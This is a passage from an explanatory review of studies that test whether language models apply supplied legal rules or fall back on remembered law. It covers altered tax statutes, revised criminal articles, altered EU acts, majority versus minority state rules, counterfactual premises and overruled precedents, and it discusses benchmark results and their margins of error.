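Kordjamshidi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to make such changes to the text of SARA's statutes and to the hand-written Prolog code that expresses them. GPT-5.2 also changed amounts in the cases by up to 30% in either direction. People checked the new rules and some of the new cases, and Prolog computed the new answers.

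The altered versions cover two tasks, calculating the tax and judging whether a statement about an amount is true, with about 100 cases each. The prompt instructs the model to treat the supplied statute as controlling even where the text differs from what it learned in training.

Changing rules and cases separately also helps distinguish the two possible causes of a wrong answer in the lease example, which could come from a remembered outcome or a remembered rule. With Alice's new income, the model has no outcome to remember, but the original rule still gives the right answer. A model that recalls outcomes should therefore do worse when either the rules or the cases change, while interference from the original rule should lower performance only when the rules change.

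### Direct answering on the changed versions

The table shows the percentage of statements about amounts that five models judged correctly when answering directly, and the average for all twelve models tested.

| Model | Quiz score | Original | Cases changed | Rules changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.5–29% | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8–37% | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
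| Claude Opus 4 | 60.2–63% | 95 | 83 | 84 | 85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5–92% | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | not reported | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 |
| Average of 12 models | | 93 | 83 | 83 | 78 |

GPT-5 lost 13 points when either the cases or the rules changed, and 25 points when both did. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had the lowest quiz scores, lost no points. Kordjamshidi and colleagues consider this contrast consistent with contamination.

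With 100 items, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. GPT-5's first fall, from 98% to 85%, is 13 points, which exceeds the margin of about eight points for that comparison. Its further fall to 73% is 12 points, only just more than the margin of 11. GPT-4.1's small gains could easily be chance. These margins assume the scores come from separate sets of cases. All the versions are based on the same cases, so the true margins are probably somewhat smaller.

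The tax calculations look different. This table gives the percentage of exactly right amounts.

| Model | Original | Cases changed | Rules changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42 | 38 | 49 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49 | 51 | 30 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 74 | 75 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 76 | 77 | 74 |
| Average of 12 models | 58 | 53 | 56 | 50 |

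Changing the rules lowered the average by only two points. Even Gemini 3 Pro, which recognized nearly every quiz item, lost only six. Recall should be easy to detect in this task, because a remembered amount will be wrong after almost any change to rates or thresholds. If every amount changed, the two-process model estimates the share of answers GPT-5 recalled as r = 0.80 − 0.77 = 0.03. Given sampling error, the share could be as high as about 0.14.

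Claude Opus 4 is the exception. On both old and new cases, it got about half the amounts right under the original rules and about a third under the changed rules. Interference would produce this pattern, whereas recall of outcomes would also have lowered its score on new cases under the original rules. Difficulty with the altered text could also explain the drop. Its accuracy in judging statements did not fall in the same way. It was 83% when only the cases changed and 85% when the rules changed as well.

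### Whether contamination explains the lower scores

The case for contamination thus rests mainly on the statements about amounts. In the version with changed rules, these statements kept their original wording and only the answers were recomputed. "Alice owes $10,000" was true and is now false. Other answers stay the same, so the drop in a model's score understates its reliance on recall. In the two-process model, if f is the share of answers that change, then

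drop = f × r

GPT-5's score dropped by 0.13. Kordjamshidi and colleagues report only overall scores, not f, the share of answers that changed, so r can't be calculated exactly. If only 13 in 100 answers changed, GPT-5 must have answered all of those from memory, and r is 1. A change of rules almost never makes a false statement about an amount true, so f should not exceed the share of statements that were originally true. If that share was about half, r is at least about 0.26, far above the 0.03 from the tax calculations.

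The two estimates have wide margins of error that just overlap, but most of the other models show the same contrast, which makes chance a less plausible explanation. A yes-or-no answer may be easier to remember than an amount. If it isn't, something besides recall must have lowered the scores on the statements.

If recall caused the losses, models that knew SARA better should have lost more. Nine of the twelve models have both a quiz score and SARA+ scores. Seven of them lost between 11 and 15 points on the statements when the rules changed, although their quiz scores ranged from about 47% to over 90%. GPT-5.1, near the bottom of that range, lost 13 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a quiz score of about 80%, lost 11. The other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, lost nothing. They had the lowest quiz scores but were also the worst of the nine at calculating tax, so it is hard to separate familiarity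 with SARA from general ability.

All twelve models scored between 80% and 85% on the statements with changed rules, whatever they had scored before. Such a narrow range suggests a common cause. Nearly every model may get the same items wrong, because the items are difficult or the answer key is wrong. The balance of answers could also explain it. The correct answers are now mostly "false", since true statements became false and false ones stayed false, so a weak model that tends to reject statements would score higher as a result.

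The versions with changed cases use new false statements, which may be harder. Each false amount differs from the correct one by about 1% to 5%. If Alice owes $12,400, a false statement might say $12,650. SARA's own false statements can be much further off. One gives $0 as the exemption for a person who is entitled to an exemption, which a model can reject without arithmetic. A model that estimated amounts roughly would do worse on the closer amounts even if it had memorized nothing. But then GPT-4o's score should have fallen the most, because it calculated only 10% of the taxes correctly, and its score stayed at 80%.

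The results with both changes are even odder, because the five models that scored lowest on the statements, at 70% to 75%, were GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and no other model calculated the tax more accurately. GPT-4o calculated only 15% of the taxes correctly but judged 80% of the statements correctly. Recall of old answers doesn't explain why models that calculate poorly would judge the statements better. Faulty items might, since a model that calculates correctly will reject a statement that the answer key wrongly marks as true. The dataset is public, so anyone could look for such items.

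Contamination may therefore have caused some of the losses on the statements. The tax calculations are the better test, because guessing an exact amount is nearly impossible, and they show little sign that contamination inflated scores much, except perhaps for a few models.

### Formal translation and the shared code

Kordjamshidi and colleagues also tested formal translation, but the model translated only the case and the question because the solver used SARA's hand-written rules. With this method, GPT-5 scored 95% on the statements about amounts in all four versions, and the average for the twelve models stayed between 92% and 95%. In the tax calculations, the method raised GPT-4o's score on the original cases from 10% to 82%. The average for these calculations was 83% on the original version and about 80% on each changed version. The researchers conclude that language models are more reliable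 at translating into formal logic than at reasoning.

The gain for weak calculators is too large to dispute. The stability is less informative, because the solver uses the same coded rules that produced the answer key. If GPT-5.2 had changed a threshold to $12,000 in the text but $12,500 in the code, a model that followed the text would be marked wrong and the solver would be marked right. Any such mismatch counts only against direct answering. A large mismatch in the main tax provisions is unlikely, since GPT-5's tax calculations were nearly as accurate under the changed rules, but the statements also cover other provisions.

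Researchers can check coded versions of real law against outside sources. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) lists several such checks. Mlang, a program for French income tax, passed all 476 usable tests that the tax administration's lawyers had written for 2018. Another project compared its code for French family benefits with the official simulator and found a rule that an existing program had left out. No tax office has applied SARA+'s changed rules, so no outside records exist for them. A second person could still check the code by coding the changed text without seeing the first person's code.

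Formal translation also shows roughly how far scores can move for reasons unrelated to memory. When only the rules changed, the models translated the same cases as before, yet o4-mini's score in the tax calculations fell from 85% to 69% and o1's from 79% to 66%. Chance may explain part of these drops, and so may translation errors that affected the answers only under the new rules. Claude Opus 4's fall from 49% to 30% in direct answering is only slightly larger, so the evidence of interference in that model is suggestive at best.

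Formal translation loses its advantage when the question is about people's status or relationships instead of amounts. GPT-5 judged 172 such statements from SARA, for example about who counts as a dependent, and got 90% right by direct answering and 81% by formal translation. Paraphrasing the cases barely changed either score. This doesn't rule out recall, because the right answers stayed the same and a remembered answer would still have been correct.

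The prompt also seems to affect how well translation works. In the earlier study by Jurayj and colleagues, GPT-5 calculated the same taxes through Prolog. Even when given SARA's hand-written rules, it got 50% of cases right and 2% wrong, and gave no answer for the rest. With the longer prompt for SARA+, which explains how to represent marriages, payments and other events and includes some of the code, it got 83% right.

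The researchers changed only numbers and dates in the SARA+ rules, to keep text and code consistent. None of the altered rules redefines a dependent, adds an exception or removes a condition. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) also varies SARA, but it deletes facts or adds contradictory ones and leaves the law unchanged.

### Changing what counts as a crime

*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a Chinese test that deals mainly with changes to legal concepts. It tests systems for legal judgment prediction, which try to forecast the outcome of a case from its facts. Chen and colleagues describe the test as based on the historical development of Chinese criminal law.

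Han and colleagues divide an article of the criminal code into six parts: who acts, what they do, what they do it to, the outward circumstances, the state of mind, and the punishment. A revision can widen or narrow the scope of a part, add or remove a condition, or change the punishment. These combinations give 31 types of revision.

Suppose an article punishes the sale of counterfeit medicine with up to three years in prison. A revision might extend it to counterfeit cosmetics, require that the seller knew about the forgery, or change the sentence to five years. No court has applied the revised article, so the right answer is sometimes missing or unclear. The researchers therefore use metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering that checks whether the output changes as it should when the input changes. If the article is extended to cosmetics, a seller of counterfeit cosmetics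 should now be guilty, and the outcome for a seller of counterfeit medicine should stay the same.

The five systems did well on cases where the revision should not change the outcome, and much worse on cases where it should. A system that ignored the revision would show the same pattern. Because LawShift separates these two kinds of cases, it gives clearer evidence than SARA+ that models can miss a change in the law.

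It is less clear why the systems missed the changes. Chen and colleagues say that the systems relied on outdated legal concepts from their training data. Han and colleagues suggest that the systems may match keywords instead of understanding the text, because every system did better when a revision was explicit than when different wording merely implied it. The five systems included older kinds of neural network as well as large language models, and Han and colleagues found that a system's architecture had a large effect on how well it adapted. A specialized predictor's failure may be weak evidence of how a chatbot would perform with the revised article in its prompt.

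The large language models adapted better than the other systems only when the prescribed sentence changed. In such cases, a model may need to do little more than copy the new number from the revised article. SARA+ contains only numerical changes, though the model must calculate with them. If language models follow numerical changes most easily, the good results on SARA+'s tax calculations may not extend to changed definitions and conditions.

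Recent models score higher on a newer Chinese test, *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers the enforcement of environmental law. For one of its 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 rewrote real provisions while the facts of the case stayed the same. The five models with the best overall results scored between 69.9 and 77.6 out of 100 on this task. GPT-5.5 itself scored 76.9, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored highest. The same models scored between 80.1 and 85.3 on reasoning about penalties under unaltered law, but that task has different questions. Without scores for the same cases under the original provisions, these results can't show whether memory interfered.

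### When following the changed text counts as an error

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) used altered European Union law for the opposite purpose, to test whether models can resist false legal sources. Its 1,127 multiple-choice questions were about how one EU act affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered the questions without any documents, with the two real acts, and with altered versions of those acts. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the altered versions, changing details such as dates, exceptions and the relation between provisions to lead the reader to a wrong answer. The correct answer was still the one under the real law.

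| Model | No documents | Real acts | Altered acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored well below that with the altered acts, which means that the documents influenced their answers. GPT-OSS 120B got 62.6% right with no documents and 13.4% with altered ones, so on at least 49% of the questions it was right without documents and wrong with the altered ones. Partial alterations also lowered accuracy. The smaller GPT-OSS 20B scored 88.4% with the real acts and 35.7% when a fifth of the passages contained alterations.

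Molfetta and colleagues call this sycophancy, meaning excessive deference to the prompt. In SARA+, the same deference would be scored as correct. The instructions partly justify the different scoring, because SARA+ treats the supplied statute as controlling, whereas the EU study's prompt lets models discount documents that seem incomplete, irrelevant or misleading. But the models in the EU study had no access to an official source, and a well-made alteration to an EU regulation looks much like an amendment, so a lawyer without such access could hardly do better.

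The EU results are good evidence that text in the prompt often overrides a model's recall of the law. This fits the small losses in SARA+'s tax calculations and makes it less likely that interference from recall is a general problem. Interference may still arise where recall is stronger. The models' scores without documents show only moderate recall of these EU acts, while a rule such as the American personal exemption appears in a great many pages of tax advice. The alterations also favoured particular wrong answers, so a model could give one without working out what the altered law implied.

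The larger models in the study tended to be more deferential. Molfetta and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length are better at rationalizing whatever text they receive. A simpler explanation is that the larger models read more accurately, since GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash also gained more from the real acts than Llama 3.1 8B. Accurate reading helps a client when the lawyer pastes in the current statute, but harms the client if the pasted version has a wrong date.

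## Common, rare and hypothetical rules compared

Researchers can sometimes get two versions of a rule without rewriting a statute. Each of the 50 American states makes its own law on most everyday disputes, and the states often answer the same legal question differently. In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, Doyle and Tucker (2026) use these disagreements as a natural experiment, meaning they study differences they did not create.

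Doyle and Tucker compare three kinds of legal rule. Most states have adopted the majority rule on a question, and a few have adopted a minority rule. A hypothetical rule answers the same question in a way that no state has adopted. They assume that the more states follow a rule, the more often it appears in the training data. If so, models should know majority rules best and hypothetical rules least.

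The rules concern damages, hearsay and noncompete agreements. Damages are the money a court orders one party to pay another for a loss. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers to prove what it asserts, and courts generally exclude it unless an exception applies. A noncompete agreement is an employee's promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving.

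For each area, Doyle and Tucker built 8 to 12 fact patterns, which are simple cases designed so that each rule gives a clear answer and the outcome depends on the rule. The model receives a fixed instruction to act as a legal expert answering an exam question, then one of the rules and a fact pattern. A model that applies whatever rule it receives should be about equally accurate with all three kinds of rule, while a model that relies on familiarity should do best with majority rules.

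### One employee under three rules

An invented example, not taken from the study, illustrates the design. Dana, a sales manager, has promised not to work for a competitor for three years after leaving her job. Under the stated facts, one year would have been reasonable, so her agreement is too long. Suppose that courts in most states shorten such an agreement to a reasonable period and courts in a few states refuse to enforce it at all. The researcher then supplies a hypothetical rule under which courts cut the agreed period in half.

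| Rule supplied | How long Dana must wait | May she join a competitor after six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: shorten to a reasonable period | 12 months | No |
| Minority: refuse to enforce | Not at all | Yes |
| Hypothetical: halve the agreed period | 18 months | No |

If a model is given the minority rule but answers that Dana must wait a year, it has probably followed the majority rule. An answer of three years would suggest a different mistake, such as overlooking that the agreement is too long.

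Dana's case is new, so a model can't remember its outcome, but it may have learned how courts usually treat overlong noncompetes. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) argue that the distinction between memorization and reasoning is too coarse for newer models. Working with puzzles about what different people know, they treat memorization as the extreme case of matching a task to a familiar template. A model that tells Dana to wait a year may be reasoning competently from the wrong template.

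### Why hypothetical rules should have come last

Doyle and Tucker found that models were most accurate on majority rules, less accurate on hypothetical rules and least accurate on minority rules. Their abstract gives this order but not the accuracies.

Familiarity alone can't explain the order. Minority rules appear in statutes or judgments and in textbooks, whereas hypothetical rules don't. If models simply did better on rules they had read more about, hypothetical rules would have come last. Doyle and Tucker therefore suggest that more common rules may interfere with uncommon rules that contradict them. On this account, memory helps models with the majority rule and hinders them with the minority rule, and their performance on the hypothetical rule shows roughly how they do without either effect.

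However, a hypothetical rule also contradicts the majority rule. A language model that recalls that courts shorten overlong noncompetes will answer incorrectly whether it is told to halve the period (the hypothetical rule) or not to enforce the agreement (the minority rule). The two-process model from the lease example therefore predicts equal scores on minority and hypothetical rules. Any benefit from having read about the minority rule should raise its score above that of the hypothetical rule, but the minority rule scored lower.

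Interference can still explain the order if models given a minority rule apply the majority rule instead more often than models given a hypothetical rule do. This is plausible because textbooks and judgments that describe a minority rule usually describe the majority rule too, and often explain why most courts reject the minority rule. A model trained to predict text may therefore have learned a strong association between the two. It is less likely to have learned one for a hypothetical rule, such as cutting noncompetes in half, because hardly anyone has written about why courts should reject it.

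Comparing the types of wrong answers could test this explanation. If it is right, models should more often tell Dana to wait a year under the minority rule than under the hypothetical one, and other mistakes should be about equally common under both. Total accuracy can't show this because it counts all wrong answers alike.

The number of states that follow a rule is also only a rough measure of how much text a model has read about it. *Place Matters* (2025), which compares models' error rates on legal questions about different places, suggests that models make fewer errors about larger jurisdictions because there is more online text about their laws. The researchers could not confirm this because they had no access to the closed models' training data. California, the most populous state, bans nearly all noncompetes, and a model has probably read more about that ban than about a rule shared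 by several small states. If some of the minority rules were this well known, it would be even harder to attribute their low scores to unfamiliarity.

A model may also be familiar with some hypothetical rules even though no American state has adopted them. Such a rule may be the law in another country, or a judge may have proposed it in a dissent. The model could then have read a fair amount about it, often without a comparison to the American majority rule.

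### Explanations other than interference

The question format alone could place accuracy under hypothetical rules between accuracy under majority and minority rules. Suppose the yes-or-no question is whether Dana may join a competitor after six months. The majority and minority rules give different answers, so the hypothetical rule must agree with one of them. If it agrees with the majority rule, a model that falls back on the majority rule will be right by luck.

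If a hypothetical rule gives the same answer as the majority rule in half of the fact patterns, the effect on scores is large. A model that follows the majority rule 20% of the time and otherwise applies the supplied rule with 94% accuracy would score about 95% on majority rules, 75% on minority rules and 85% on hypothetical ones. The majority rule would interfere equally with the minority and hypothetical rules, and the difference between their scores would come from the answer format. Questions on which each rule gives a different answer avoid this problem. They are easy to write for damages, where each rule can lead to a different sum, but harder to write for hearsay, because a court usually either admits a statement or excludes it.

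Wording is another possible cause. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama et al., 2025) found that small changes in the format of a question can alter models' legal conclusions. Doyle and Tucker use a fixed prompt, but the text of the rule still has to change. A minority rule with two negatives might produce more errors than a plainly worded majority rule, regardless of how often either appeared in the training data. Testing several paraphrases of each rule would show how much the phrasing matters.

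Some rules also take more steps to apply, and accuracy can fall steeply as steps are added. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang and Gray (2025) tested reasoning models on three tasks in comparing court cases. The models were highly accurate at the simplest task, identifying distinctions between cases. They scored between 64.82% and 92.09% at analysing the argumentative support for a distinction, and between 11.46% and 33.99% at judging whether it was significant. Differences in complexity could therefore easily outweigh differences in familiarity. Researchers who invent a rule for a test have good reason to keep it simple, while a real minority rule includes any complications the courts have added. Models could score higher on hypothetical rules than on minority rules for that reason alone.

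A model might also treat an obviously hypothetical rule differently from a minority rule. If a rule is strange, or the prompt labels it as an assumption, the model can tell that it should follow the text. A minority rule lacks that signal, so a model told to act as a legal expert may mistake it for a misstatement of the usual law, like the errors that some exam questions include for candidates to correct. The wrong answers would still come from remembered law, but a sentence stating that the supplied rule governs the case could be enough to correct them. The prompt for SARA+, the altered tax cases described above, contains such an instruction.

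The test is small, with 24 to 36 fact patterns for each kind of rule (8 to 12 in each of three areas). At about 80% accuracy, 30 fact patterns give a margin of error of about 14 points, and the difference between two kinds of rule has a margin of about 20 points. The margin for the difference may be somewhat smaller because both kinds are tested on the same facts. Adding fact patterns helps more than testing more models, since one badly written case can cause errors in every model. If interference affects minority and hypothetical rules equally, minority rules would still score lowest about half the time by chance.

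Doyle and Tucker also conclude that benchmarks built on common legal materials probably overstate how well models reason about law. This conclusion is safer than the one about interference because it depends mainly on models scoring higher on majority rules, though wording and complexity could also have contributed to those higher scores. In SARA+, by contrast, changing the statutes lowered the average score on tax calculations by only two points. One possible reason for the difference is that the changes in SARA+ were numerical. Another is that majority rules on damages and hearsay are standard in American legal education, so models may remember them more strongly than the details of a tax provision.

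### Premises that contradict what a model knows

Experiments outside law offer some support for interference. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) opens with the question of which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside its knowledge that Paris is in France while still using its knowledge that the tower is in Paris. Applying an unfamiliar legal rule also requires setting aside some knowledge while using the rest. A judge who applies a new rule about noncompetes still relies on existing law about what makes a contract valid.

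Yamin and colleagues tested this with yes-or-no questions about causes. In each prompt, they told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked about a causal link that might or might not depend on the assumption. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o and GPT-5 for each of the four kinds of assumption. Guessing would score 50%.

| Assumption | Example | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
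| Agrees with what the model knows | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does it cause infrastructure damage? | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does it promote cactus growth? | About 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain cause flooding? | High, with GPT-5 close to 100% |

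Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step did not remove the problem. Extra training on 160 examples with written reasoning raised its accuracy to about 90% when the assumption added new information, but helped only slightly when the assumption contradicted what it had already learned.

The first three rows have the same order as Doyle and Tucker's result if a hypothetical rule resembles new information and a minority rule resembles a contradiction. Yamin and colleagues regard new information as a weaker form of conflict, since a model presumably has a weak expectation that rain does not make children eat vegetables. By the same reasoning, a rule that most courts have expressly rejected might conflict more strongly with a model's training than a rule nobody has considered. But the analogy is loose, because the rule about halving noncompetes replaces the majority rule, while the claim about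 Timmy does not replace any known fact.

The 50% score is also hard to interpret. On questions where the assumption reverses the answer, a model that always ignored it would score close to zero. Yamin and colleagues describe the models as wavering between stored facts and the supplied premise. The wording of the questions may partly explain this. In the direct prompt, they asked whether one event "logically" causes another and invited the model to extrapolate beyond the given context. A sensible person could assume that rain expands deserts and still answer that heavy rain is bad for cacti. A legal test can avoid much of this ambiguity by stating that the supplied rule is the law.

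Newer models have similar trouble with the rules of a rare chess variant. Co and Konuganti, in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on atomic chess, in which every capture also destroys the neighbouring pieces. They chose 200 positions where the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess, so every position is equivalent to an outcome-changing case. The models' moves reduced their chance of winning 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under the atomic rules as under the ordinary rules. More reasoning effort narrowed the gap.

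Atomic chess is a real variant that people play online, so it corresponds to a minority rule. It may also be harder, because a player has to work out what each explosion removes. A newly invented variant of similar difficulty would supply the missing equivalent of a hypothetical rule. If models played the invented variant better than atomic chess, Doyle and Tucker's result would seem much less likely to be an accident of a few legal questions.

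### Ignoring the supplied rule and applying it too widely

Yamin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. In context-ignoring, a model ignores the premise and answers from stored knowledge, so it might answer "France" to the question about Paris and Italy. In context-overfitting, it follows the premise even when it is irrelevant to the question. Asked where the Eiffel Tower would be if New York were in Canada, it might answer "Canada".

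The researchers also trained small models from scratch on invented facts, partly to test whether the difficulty comes from the way companies train chatbots to be factual. Each fact linked two made-up entities, and the models learned to combine two facts to reach a third. The researchers then trained the models further on examples with altered facts. The altered fact was the first step of the chain in a third of the examples, the last step in another third, and irrelevant to the question in the rest.

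The small models soon learned to repeat the entity named in the altered fact. This shortcut gave the right answer whenever the altered fact was the last step of the chain, but the models never did well when the altered fact was irrelevant. Further training had not simply made them forget what they knew, because they had no trouble learning a different new task, writing out the intermediate steps. Accuracy approached 100% on all three kinds of question when training included altered facts from the start.

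Chatbots mostly made the opposite mistake and kept relying on stored facts. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards factual answers, though they did not test that explanation directly. The contrast suggests that training a model to follow supplied rules more closely may replace one error with the other. After the extra training, Llama 3.1 8B, a small chatbot model, became less accurate when given irrelevant assumptions, whereas GPT-4o became more accurate.

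A model would be ignoring the supplied rule if it told Dana to wait a year when the prompt states that courts do not enforce overlong noncompetes. The answer might read well and even quote the rule before departing from it. A model would be applying the rule too widely if Dana's agreement ran for only one year, which the facts describe as reasonable, and the model still released her from it, because the minority rule covers only agreements that are too long. It might also strike out her separate promise to keep customer lists secret. A related error is to trust a supplied text that is not the law, as models did with the altered EU acts that Molfetta and colleagues gave them.

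Doyle and Tucker's fact patterns can reveal only the first of these errors. The outcome of every case depends on the supplied rule, so a model that applied that rule to everything would answer them all correctly. Adding the one-year version of Dana's agreement would expose the second error, because all three rules leave a reasonable agreement in force.

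## Precedents that are overruled or altered

State courts disagree with one another about the law, and a court can also overrule its own past decisions. After an overruling, a model has to detect the change, determine how much of the old decision is still law, and decide new cases under the new rule. Amended statutes pose a similar problem, but a legislature publishes the new wording in place of the old. When two judgments conflict, which one governs depends on the dates, the facts and the rank of the courts.

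### What an overruling changes

Suppose that in 2004 the Supreme Court of a fictional country held, in *Marsh*, that a hotel must pay for anything stolen from its cloakroom, however careful it was. In 2019 the same court overruled *Marsh* and held that a hotel must pay only if it was careless. Omar's coat was stolen from a well-guarded hotel cloakroom in 2025. He loses under the new rule, although he would have won under *Marsh*.

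Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, set out exact conditions for such a change. They want to help check programs that predict the outcomes of civil cases, and they use modal logic, a formal language that can express what holds at other times or in other cases. Each case in their model has facts, a court, a date and a winner. The model also records which courts rank above which, and whose decisions bind whom. The power to overrule follows from these two relations:

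court X can overrule court Y ⇔ X ranks above Y, or X and Y are the same court and its own decisions do not bind it

In their simplified version of the court hierarchy in England and Wales, the Supreme Court can overrule any court, including itself. The Court of Appeal can overrule the High Court but not itself, because its own decisions bind it.

A later case overrules an earlier one if four conditions hold:

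- The earlier case is relevant to the later one.
- The later case came out the other way.
- The later court has the power to overrule the earlier court.
- The later decision is not *per incuriam*, which means, roughly, that the court did not go against a binding precedent without the authority to do so.

A court hearing a new case must look for relevant earlier decisions by courts that bind it. It can disregard its own *per incuriam* decisions and any decisions that a later case has overruled. If the remaining precedents conflict, the most recent decision of the highest court prevails.

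Di Florio and colleagues deliberately leave "relevant" undefined, but one definition they describe suits the hotel example. Under it, a precedent is relevant if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won the precedent. Suppose that in 2019 the Supreme Court had instead ruled for a hotel because the guest had refused a free locker. That guest's claim would be weaker than the one in *Marsh*, so *Marsh* would not be relevant to it, and the court would have distinguished *Marsh* without overruling it. Nobody offered Omar a locker, so *Marsh* would still govern his case and he would win.

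Under these definitions, a later decision contrary to a relevant precedent counts as an overruling even if the court never mentions the precedent. Lawyers are usually more cautious about overruling by implication, and researchers who build datasets tend to count only overrulings that a court expressly declares.

The definitions also cannot represent partial overruling, because the model records only who won. Courts often overrule only part of a decision. In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the US Supreme Court barred juries deciding on a death sentence from hearing evidence about the murder victim and the family's loss. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the Court overruled *Booth* on that evidence but left in place its ban on relatives giving their opinions of the crime, the defendant and the proper sentence. An Oklahoma court later treated that ban as overruled too. In *Bosse v. Oklahoma* (2016),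 the Supreme Court set the Oklahoma ruling aside and held that it alone can overrule its own precedents.

An earlier decision can also regain its force, and Di Florio and colleagues describe two ways. In the first, the Court of Appeal overrules a High Court decision but disregards a binding Supreme Court precedent. Its decision is then *per incuriam* and has no power to overrule, so the High Court decision still stands. In the second, the High Court departs from a Court of Appeal precedent, which it normally may not do, but the Supreme Court had already overruled that precedent. The High Court was therefore free to depart from it, and its decision is good law.

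Under the definitions, a precedent that was validly overruled stays overruled even if the decision that overruled it is later overruled. If the Supreme Court returned to the old hotel rule in 2030, guests like Omar would win again because of the 2030 decision, and *Marsh* would stay overruled. Whether they win under *Marsh* or the 2030 decision matters only in a test where the model must say which case to cite as well as who wins.

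### Spotting, naming and applying an overruling

The easiest task is to recognize a sentence in which a court overrules something. LegalBench includes such a task, and *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) describes the dataset it is based on. Attorneys at the legal research company Casetext picked out sentences from judicial opinions that overrule earlier law, and the company added randomly selected sentences as negative examples. Random sentences rarely mention overruling, so a program that searched for the word "overrule" would probably score well. Its errors would mostly be on sentences in which a judge overrules an objection.

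Naming the overruled case is harder, because an opinion may cite dozens of cases and overrule only one. Lawyers have long paid for this information from commercial services called citators, such as Shepard's and KeyCite, whose editors read later cases and flag the precedents that those cases weaken. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) notes that citators make mistakes, and tests how well language models classify a later court's treatment of a precedent, for instance as overruling, criticizing or distinguishing it.

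Deciding a new case under the changed law tests rule application most directly. A model could name *Booth* as the case that *Payne* overruled and still wrongly let a relative recommend the death penalty. *Thomson* (2026), the technical report on a legal model, includes a partial test with 401 scenarios in which a user tells the model to draft a passage of argument that relies on an overruled case. The model should decline or explain why the case cannot be used. This tests whether a model recognizes bad law under pressure, but does not require it to work out who wins under current law.

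### Naming the case that the Supreme Court overruled

The fullest study of the naming task, *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025), uses 236 pairs of real US Supreme Court cases from a list in the *Constitution Annotated*, an official commentary on the US Constitution. The list includes a pair only if a majority of the court expressly stated that it was overruling the earlier case. For each pair, the model received the full text of the later decision, including concurring and dissenting opinions. The median length of these texts was 17,607 words.

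Zhang and colleagues asked three questions about each pair. The open question was which case or cases the decision had overruled, and an answer counted as correct only if it named them all. GPT-4o marked these answers and agreed with human experts on 98% of a sample. The other two questions were whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, and whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible. The model could answer these two with "true", "false" or "unknown".

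| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

The researchers conclude that models rely on shallow heuristics. They cite the last two columns, where models easily rejected an impossible claim but often failed to confirm a true one that the text states outright. The reversed question does allow such a heuristic, because the model had the year of each case and could answer without reading the opinion.

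The confirmation scores are a limited measure of how well a model reads. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right cases in 173 pairs but confirmed the overruling in only 100, so in at least 73 pairs it named the cases without confirming the overruling. It answered "unknown" 131 times and "false" only 5 times, which suggests excessive caution more than poor reading. GPT-5, by contrast, answered "unknown" 3 times and "false" 55 times.

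The right answer to the confirmation question was also always "true", so a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%. A better test would add later decisions that only cite or distinguish the earlier case, for which the right answer is "false". Without them, the study cannot show whether GPT-5 can tell an overruling from a decision that leaves the precedent in force.

The models made three kinds of error on the open question. Some answers were incomplete, such as one that named *South Carolina v. Gathers* as overruled by *Payne* but left out *Booth*. Others named a case that the opinion cites but does not overrule. A few named a case that does not appear in the opinion. For *Garland v. Washington* (1914), for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered *Miles v. Graham* (1925).

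Zhang and colleagues treat that answer as a failure of temporal reasoning, but the model may also have recalled *Miles v. Graham* as an overruled case and linked it to the wrong decision. The Supreme Court rejected *Miles* in 1939, in *O'Malley v. Woodrough*, a case about taxing judges' salaries. One answer from a model that got almost everything wrong is weak evidence, but reading the opinion would not produce this kind of error.

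### Why GPT-5 did worse on older cases

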